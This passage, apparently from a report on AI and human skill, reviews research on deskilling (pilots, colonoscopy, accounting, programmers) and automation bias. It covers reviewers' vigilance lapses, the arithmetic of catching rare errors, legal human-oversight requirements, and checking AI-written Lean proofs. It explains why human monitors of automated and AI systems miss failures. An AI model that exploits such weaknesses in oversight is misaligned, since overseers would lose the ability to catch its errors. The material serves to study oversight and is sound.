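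Casner explained the difference to Inside Science. Without the computer, a pilot has to build and keep updating a mental picture of where the plane is and where it should be going. He called this "flat-out intellectual work". Well-drilled movements need much less thought. Pilots who rely on the computer's map, like drivers who rely on GPS, get little practice at forming that picture.

Unequal practice may explain part of the result. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none practiced navigating without the computer. Still, participants in the 1971 study practiced neither kind of skill, and their mental skills faded more.

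Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group. They found that pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), and they suggest that pilots keep their skills by closely following what the computer does. But people whose minds wander may make more mistakes whatever equipment they use.

Regulators have mostly responded by asking for more hand-flying. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, and its European counterpart issued similar advice that year. Three years later, the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had limited means of knowing how often airline pilots flew by hand. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to train pilots to fly by hand when airspeed readings become unreliable.

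That is very close to the fault Casner's pilots handled worst, but rehearsing it may not be enough. Pilots who reported practicing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Flying by hand also gives pilots no practice at navigating while the computer still does it.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

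The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI program can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced such a program in late 2021. The program was then on some days and off others, so the 19 doctors still did many examinations without it. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

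| Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before the program arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| Without AI, afterward | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| With AI, afterward | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most. They suggest that doctors who get used to the program's help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected computer support.

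This explanation is about attention more than skill. The doctors had decades of experience and are unlikely to have forgotten how to find growths while they were still looking for them regularly. Each period lasted only about three months, and they did 648 examinations without AI in the second, not far below the 795 in the first.

The result for examinations with AI is also puzzling. In a randomized trial, the same program raised detection by about a fifth. If the patients and the doctors' care had stayed the same, the doctors should have found growths in about 34 percent of examinations with AI, but they found them in 25.3 percent. Something probably lowered detection whether the program was on or off. The doctors may have become less careful in general or more hurried, or their patients may have had fewer growths to find.

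Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022 and the centers used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this increase might explain the drop. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped test this explanation. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come, so their adjustments could have missed a change in the mix of patients.

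Most of the drop came from a few doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a decline that could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall drop would have been about 2 points instead of 6. Results also fell the most at the centers that started with the best ones. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

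Similar centers without AI, followed over the same months, would have made a useful comparison group. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor would spend one period with AI and another without it. Their study is a good reason to keep measuring what doctors find without AI, but only weak evidence that AI made them worse at finding it. If AI did make them worse, earlier trials may have exaggerated its benefits, because the doctors working without it may have been performing below their usual level.

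### An accounting firm without its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm that discovered its loss of skill only after it removed a program it had relied on. The firm, which has nearly 1,000 employees, began using the program in 2008 to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. A company's accounts spread the cost of these assets over several years, but its tax return may spread it differently. Suppose a machine costs €100,000, and in the first year the accounts write off €10,000 while the tax return claims €25,000. An accountant has to record the €15,000 difference, track it in later years, and do the same for every other asset.

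The program did this automatically and produced reports in the format of the tax forms. It was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking the reports, although they were legally responsible for them. They rarely used the feature that explained the calculations. The firm had appointed one accountant to keep up with the rules and train the others, one of whom recalled tuning out because the software would take care of any changes.

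In 2015 the managers replaced the program with a general accounting system so that the whole firm would use the same software. The appointed expert left soon afterward. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had been recording the differences, and the accountants hadn't known they had to.

They had also been unable to tell the managers everything the new system would need, according to an earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018). One accountant recalled that the missing function had been left out as a "luxury feature".

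The firm hired consultants from the program's maker to trace the errors. The accountants studied tax law, worked backward from the old program's reports and wrote manuals for one another. The managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. One of them had never done this work by hand before the program arrived, so she had to learn it for the first time.

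The evidence comes from interviews, and only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves. Nobody tested the accountants' skills. A badly planned software change could have caused some of the same errors among people whose skills were intact, but it would not explain why experienced accountants then struggled to do the work by hand or took so long to recover.

### Programmers learning a new library

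*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is the best test of never-skilling among these studies because it assigned access to AI at random. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

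The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to InfoQ (2026), though the paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the chatbot. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what had gone wrong, while the typical AI user ran into one.

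Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the chatbot.

| How they used AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
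| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the chatbot, so more skilled or more curious programmers may have chosen the more effective ways. But the seven who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI write everything, so learning need not have added much time.

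The trial lasted about an hour and had no follow-up, so it didn't measure whether programmers who hadn't learned Trio that day caught up later.

Many programmers now use agents, which edit the code directly, instead of chatbots. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the code themselves. The agent users worked faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then added features using only the chatbot, the agent users did only slightly better than the others, although they had started with better code.

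Students with weaker coding skills who used the agent produced code as accurate as stronger students did, but they understood it less well. An employer could not have told the two groups apart from the code alone.

Experienced programmers also seem to practice some skills less. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that they break large problems into parts and step through code with a debugger less often when they use AI. In another survey, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2 percent of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge. Both surveys collected opinions and did not test anyone's skill.

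There are gains too. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9 percent said they had taken on work that had been beyond their reach. Some also reported learning new skills with AI. The survey didn't test what they could do without AI, but taking on unfamiliar work gives people a chance to learn that they wouldn't otherwise have.

### How quickly skills fade and whether they return

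| Field | What weakened | Time with the tool | Evidence of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline flying | Tracking position and diagnosing faults, more than hand-flying | Most of a career | Pilots with recent practice fly better by hand; no test of the mental skills |
| Colonoscopy | Finding growths without AI, if AI caused the drop | About 3 months | None |
| Accounting | Knowing what to record for fixed assets, and how | 7 years | Clear improvement within about 2 years |
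| Programming | Learning a new library | Less than an hour | None |

The effects in these studies appeared over very different lengths of time, which suggests that the studies measured different things. A failure to learn can show up within an hour, and people can become less attentive within weeks. Losing a well-learned skill probably takes longer, and how long seems to depend on the kind of skill.

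Scheduled practice is the obvious remedy, but employers have to pay for it, as they do for practice in traditional navigation. Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practice navigation and fault-finding more often, perhaps on computer-based simulators. *Flying the Needles* suggests letting long-haul pilots also fly shorter routes, which would give them more practice without extra training sessions.

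The doctors at the Polish centers already had something like scheduled practice, since they did nearly half of their examinations without AI. If Budzyń and colleagues are right, that was not enough to keep their detection rates from falling. Practice may work less well in colonoscopy than in flight simulators because a doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't find out, while a pilot sees a mistake almost at once. A clinic could add feedback by having a second doctor or the AI program review recordings of unaided examinations.

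The programming trial suggests that people who are still learning should ask AI for explanations and fix their own errors, but employees facing deadlines may have good reason not to.

### When losing a skill is harmless

A defender of automation can argue that people don't need to be able to do a task unaided if the tool is always there and does it better. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept this for truly obsolete skills, such as changing gears by hand in a car with an automatic transmission. Even at the accounting firm, the accountants wanted the automation back, and keeping the old program might have been cheaper than retraining them.

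Some skill loss can be worthwhile even if the tool is sometimes unavailable. For example, AI might raise detection in colonoscopy by 8.1 percentage points, the average in a review of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, but lower it by 6 points whenever the program is off. A clinic would then find growths in more patients overall if it used AI in more than about 43 percent of examinations. But this assumes that AI adds the 8.1 points to the detection rate doctors had before they started using it. In Poland, the doctors found growths slightly less often with AI than they had alone a few months earlier. That difference could be chance, but if AI caused it, using AI more often would not make up for the loss.

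The reply also depends on the tool staying available. The managers removed a working accounting program for reasons unrelated to its performance, and they didn't know how much the accountants depended on it. An organization that relies on this reply should at least find out what its people can still do without its software before changing it.

People can correct some of the errors made by a tool that outperforms them, as the dermatologists did with about a third of their model's errors. If people lost this skill, they and the tool together would perform worse, even if the tool were always available. The loss would be harmless only if people no longer improved on the tool's results and nobody relied on them to check those results.

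The accounting case also raises a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will move up to specifying what AI systems should do. The accountants could no longer specify what their software had to do, because they had forgotten, or never learned, the work it did. The firm recovered partly because it could hire people from the program's maker who still understood the work. If the maker had lost that knowledge too, the firm would have had to reconstruct it from the tax law and its old reports.

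## Watching a machine that is almost always right

The accountants who lost track of their clients' fixed assets had stopped checking their software's reports because the reports were always right. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people in such jobs tend to check badly and why they struggle when the machine fails.

### The ironies of automation

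Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants that run continuous processes. An engineer who considers operators slow and unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the engineer couldn't work out how to automate, much like the people in Licklider's "humanly extended machine". These operators mostly watch the automatic system and take over when something goes wrong.

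The tests of airline pilots suggest that the skills needed to take over from a machine fade without practice. A practiced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. He then can't easily tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effects of his own corrections. He will probably have to take over when the plant is already behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual.

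An operator who takes over in an emergency also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that feel. Bainbridge added that many automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have that experience.

People can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens, which makes watching for faults harder than it looks. An alarm can detect faults for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators log the readings, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

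Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If the system decides faster and takes more into account than the operator can, she can't follow its decisions as they happen. She can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgment wasn't good enough for the job, it is unclear why anyone should prefer hers when she and the system disagree. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", which goes too far, because judging a result can be much easier than producing it, as with the shopkeeper's rough estimate.

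Her remedies included a period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of masking a developing fault. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators have to learn general strategies as well as responses to particular failures. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Managers, however, probably hope that automation will reduce training costs.

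### Attention on a long watch

Bainbridge's claim about attention came from Norman Mackworth's work. Mackworth studied lapses of attention for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War because radar operators were missing submarines. In his clock test, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one small step every second. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice as far, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16 percent of these jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

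Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's figures don't quite support this, since his volunteers still caught nearly three quarters of the jumps at the end. But those jumps came every two or three minutes on average, while a reliable machine may go months between failures.

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even in short tasks. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. The searchers missed it 7 percent of the time when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent of the time when only one in a hundred did.

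People are worse at catching a machine's failures when they have other work to do. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated flight and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low reliability. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures.

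The busiest people missed the most, so boredom can't explain the lapses. A person with several tasks has good reason to look less often at the one that seems to run well without help. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that these lapses happen to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't prevent them.

### Missed errors and bad advice

Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistakes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, she follows a wrong instruction from the machine even though other information contradicts it.

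Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested people on a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students with the aid knew that it made mistakes and that the gauges and map did not.

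| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

In the 1999 study, students with the aid responded correctly to five more events over the whole session than students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses when the aid worked and lost about 6 when it didn't. The paper's abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but that was true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aid was therefore worth having only if a mistake made when it failed was less than about 1.8 times as serious as one it prevented when it worked. It might not have been worth having in a cockpit, where an unannounced failure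 can be far more serious than a late radio call.

The students underestimated the aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions. They estimated that it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. An employer therefore can't assume that people who doubt a machine will check it. The students had little practice and nothing at stake, however, so the size of the effect may differ for professionals.

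In another study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because an instruction from the machine gives a person something to check, while nothing reminds her to look for a problem the machine hasn't reported. Working in pairs reduced neither kind of error.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

When errors are rare, even a reviewer who never gets tired can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a machine's outputs is wrong, and that she checks 100,000 outputs, catching 80 percent of the errors but also flagging 2 percent of the good outputs by mistake. She catches 80 of the 100 errors and raises 1,998 false alarms on the 99,900 good outputs, so only about one alarm in 26 is real.

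If the machine's error rate is e, the reviewer catches a share c of the errors, and she wrongly flags a share f of the good outputs, then the share of her alarms that are real is

c·e / (c·e + f·(1 − e))

The table shows what happens to the same reviewer as the machine improves.

| Machine's error rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 200 | 1,980 | 1 in 3.5 |
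| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 1,998 | 1 in 26 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 2,000 | 1 in 251 |

As the machine improves, fewer errors get through, so the public is safer, but the reviewer catches fewer errors for the same work. If she replaced every output she flagged with her own answer, at one error in 1,000 she would fix at most 80 outputs and might spoil 1,998 correct ones. She therefore has to investigate each alarm. At five minutes per alarm, finding each real error takes more than two hours when the machine errs once in 1,000 outputs, and about 21 hours when it errs once in 10,000. That time is worth spending if the error would crash a plane, but not if it is a typing mistake.

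A second reviewer can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose she is as accurate as the first, makes her mistakes independently, and checks only the flagged outputs. At one error in 1,000, she confirms 64 of the 80 real errors and 40 of the 1,998 false alarms. Most of the remaining alarms are then real, but the two reviewers together miss 36 errors, compared with 20 for the first alone.

The table assumes that the reviewer's accuracy stays the same, which is optimistic. Someone who finds that 25 of her last 26 alarms were false will probably start flagging fewer outputs, which reduces the false alarms but also lets more errors through. She also has little chance to learn, because if she checks 100 outputs a day and one in 10,000 is wrong, an error comes up only about once every 100 working days.

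Airports deal with this by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags, which gives screeners practice and lets managers measure how many they catch. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting it. Telling operators right after each test that the error was planted should prevent most of that distrust.

### The *Royal Majesty*

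On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was killed or injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

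Less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and heading and ignores wind and current. The receiver, in a chart room behind the officers' console, chirped for one second and then displayed "DR" and "SOL" in very small letters. The installer had not connected a louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. For more than 34 hours the autopilot steered by estimated positions while wind and sea pushed the ship off course.

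The crew had several checks, but most of them depended on the same faulty information. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, as the master required, but they took it from the GPS receiver. The autopilot had an alarm that compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning, but both now used the same speed and heading, so they agreed. An officer doing the dead reckoning by hand from the same speed and heading readings would have gotten much the same wrong answer. The errors in the two positions had a correlation of almost 1, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake.

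Two independent instruments could have revealed the error. The depth alarm was still on its harbor setting of zero. The Loran-C, a radio navigation receiver, showed the right position when the ship ran aground, but the second officer, then on watch, treated it as a backup to use only if the GPS failed.

That evening the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. He couldn't see the buoy itself because of glare from the sunset, and he didn't tell the master that. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. When lookouts reported unexpected red lights, and later blue and white water ahead, he did nothing.

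Loss of skill doesn't explain much of this. The officers had learned their trade on older ships, and noticing a missing buoy takes no rare ability. The NTSB suggested that three and a half years of reliable GPS had persuaded them they didn't need a second source. But automation bias doesn't fully explain why the second officer reported a buoy to the master without having seen it, and the NTSB also blamed the company's training and the design of the equipment. It concluded that a connected external alarm would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. We can't tell from a single accident how often crews miss a failure like this, because crews who notice in time are rarely the subject of a report.

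### Air France 447

On Air France flight 447, the automation failed obviously, as Bainbridge had recommended it should, and the crew still lost control. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on June 1, 2009, with 228 people on board. The French accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, and the autopilot switched itself off with a warning.

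The captain was resting, so two copilots had to take over. The one at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. Within a minute the plane had climbed, slowed and begun to stall, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned but didn't recognize the stall either. The plane hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had switched off, and everyone on board died.

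The original fault left no airspeed display wrong for much longer than a minute. According to the BEA's simulation, if the pilot had not touched the controls, the plane would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would hardly have changed at first.

The copilots had never trained in flight to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped several times while the plane was still stalled. The computers rejected the data it relied on when the measured speed was very low. An A330's computers normally prevent a stall, but they had turned off this protection when the speed readings failed. The BEA thinks the pilot at the controls may not have realized this and may have feared that he was flying too fast. Nobody can know what he believed, but his confusion fits Bainbridge's point that understanding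 a situation takes time. He had less than a minute, whereas the plant operators she described took at least a quarter of an hour to get a feel for the process.

The BEA also studied 13 similar failures on Airbus A330s and A340s. The autopilot switched off every time, and nine crews got a stall warning. None of the crews appears to have followed the official procedure, yet every plane stayed within its safe limits. So crews can usually survive false airspeed readings, even though Casner's pilots also handled them badly. But 13 cases are too few to show that the danger was small. If one crew in ten lost control, there would still be about a one in four chance that all 13 crews would keep control.

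### Why flying became safer anyway

Flying has become much safer during the decades in which airlines automated it. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* that a passenger's risk of dying fell roughly 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. It would be very hard to argue from a few famous accidents that automation had made flying more dangerous overall.

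Bainbridge's argument doesn't require that. Suppose automation prevents 95 of every 100 accidents and causes five new ones. The total falls from 100 to 10, but half of those 10 involve people who failed to watch the automation or take over from it. Someone who read only the accident reports would be misled about whether the automation was worth having.

Automation doesn't account for the whole improvement, because engines, weather radar, air traffic control and training got better too. Around 1980, airlines began teaching copilots to challenge their captains and captains to listen, after accidents in which someone in the cockpit had seen the danger but had not pressed the point. Simulators let crews rehearse failures that would be too dangerous to practice in the air. Nobody has cleanly divided the improvement among these causes.

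Some of the most useful automation has monitored pilots' flying and warned them of danger, rather than needing pilots to monitor it. Crews used to fly working planes into hillsides, often in cloud or at night. Since the 1970s, ground-proximity systems have sounded an alarm when a plane gets dangerously close to terrain. The machine does the tedious monitoring, which it does well, and the pilot only has to respond to a loud, specific warning.

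Investigators also get faults removed so that pilots don't face them again. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace the type of speed probe that iced up on flight 447, and the airline had modified its first plane on May 30, two days before the accident. Afterward, the BEA asked regulators to require pilots to regularly practice recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. This sort of learning depends on independent investigators who publish what went wrong.

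### Computers that read mammograms

Researchers have tested both ways of sharing the monitoring between people and machines in breast cancer screening. Radiologists look for rare cancers among thousands of healthy women, much as a reviewer looks for rare errors in a machine's mostly correct output. From 1998, American clinics could use computer-aided detection, a program that marked suspicious spots on X-rays for the radiologist to consider. It seemed to help in early tests.

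Computer-aided detection did not make mammogram screening more accurate in ordinary clinics. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined about 429,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which introduced the software. After its introduction, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The proportion of recalled women who had cancer fell from about one in 24 to one in 31. Radiologists found slightly more of the cancers, but that could have been chance.

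Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied about 626,000 mammograms from a later period, when radiologists were less likely to be still learning to use the program. Radiologists found 85.3 percent of cancers with the program and 87.3 percent without it. Those who worked both ways also found fewer cancers when they used it. Perhaps they made omission errors because they looked less carefully at areas the program had not marked.

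Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested commission errors by asking 27 radiologists to put mammograms into standard categories of suspicion and giving them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

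Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five people. The machine was also not almost always right, since 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main part of the test were wrong. Experience may not protect against omission errors either. In a simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, the more experienced pilots were more likely to miss automation failures.

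Newer trials have had much better results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the final results of a large Swedish trial. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, a program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

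The program thus showed the clinic where a second reader would be most useful. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening in the AI group detected 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading work. According to a summary by epocrates, 98.5 percent of healthy women in each group got an all-clear, so false alarms did not rise.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is how many women with a normal result are diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. That happened to 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cases against 93. The trial showed that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully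 worse by this measure, but the difference is too small to show that it was better.

A German study by Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025) used AI as a check on the radiologist. If she judged a mammogram normal but the program rated it highly suspicious, an alarm prompted her to look again. This happened about 4,000 times and led to about 200 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 20 alarms. The radiologists chose when to use the program, so the comparison was not randomized, but cancer detection was clearly higher when they used it and recalls were not.

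The programs of the 2020s are much more accurate than the ones Fenton studied, so the better results don't prove that the division of work helped. It probably did, because the machine directed the radiologists' attention to particular cases instead of adding marks to nearly every image. Neither study tested the program making all the decisions alone, so neither can show how much the radiologists still contributed.

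### Laws that require a human reviewer

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to review those decisions. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. Worse, he argued, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because officials can point to the reviewer as a safeguard and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. He proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

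Green is right to ask for evidence, but measuring how well a reviewer catches errors leaves out other things she can do. She can hear an appeal, or learn a fact that the algorithm never received, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. These are good reasons to give people affected by a decision someone to talk to, but much weaker reasons to have that person approve thousands of decisions a day.

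Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more careful than many of the policies Green criticized. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or to decide who gets public benefits. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

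These duties were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias will help overseers resist bad advice more than notice what the system has missed. Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals, but they worked as a crew, so Article 14's requirement that two people confirm a match separately may work better, provided they decide independently. The article does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

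## Checking results that one could not have produced

A radiologist who checks a program's reading of a mammogram needs almost as much skill as one who reads it from scratch. In some other work, checking an answer is far easier than finding it, so people might be able to oversee a machine that is much better at the work than they are. Mathematics is the best place to test this hope, because AI has recently proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and software can check a proof step by step.

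### When checking is easier

To find the prime factors of 1,022,117 by hand, a person could divide it by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn. She would need 169 divisions to reach 1,009, which goes into it exactly 1,013 times. If a machine gives her the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, she can check it with one multiplication. The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them grows quickly as numbers get longer, and online encryption depends on it, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Researchers generally believe that many other problems are also hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. Nobody had proved this by early December 2026, and the question, known as P versus NP, is one of the most famous in mathematics.

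A small change in a claim can make it much harder to check. If a machine proposes a delivery route through 50 towns, anyone can check that it is under 2,000 kilometers long by adding up the distances. But the total doesn't show that no shorter route exists, and there is no known way to check this that is quick in every case. Claims that something is absent, such as a tumor in an X-ray or a bug in a program, are also hard to check, because the reviewer has to search everywhere the machine searched.

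A forecast is easy to check, but only after the event. A business strategy may be impossible to check even then, because nobody sees how the alternatives would have turned out. Much of what an overseer would like to know is hard to check for one of these reasons.

### What Lean checks

Mathematicians leave many small steps out of a written proof and trust the reader to fill them in. In a formal proof, a computer checks every step against the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean, the most popular program for this. Lean's core, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step. This check doesn't require understanding why the proof works, just as a person can multiply two factors to check their product without knowing how anyone found them.

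Writing proofs in this form used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and had about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But in Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Buzzard's statement is false.

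That mistake is harmless because Lean would reject any proof of a false statement. A slip that made the statement trivially true would be worse, since Lean would accept an easy proof and the result would look like a great theorem.

An expert can spot the zero at once, but some statements are much longer. Buzzard describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Someone has to read those lines to know whether a proof of the formal statement would prove the conjecture itself.

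### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 45 percent came with some Lean code, according to Xena. A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of the manuscripts without Lean code.

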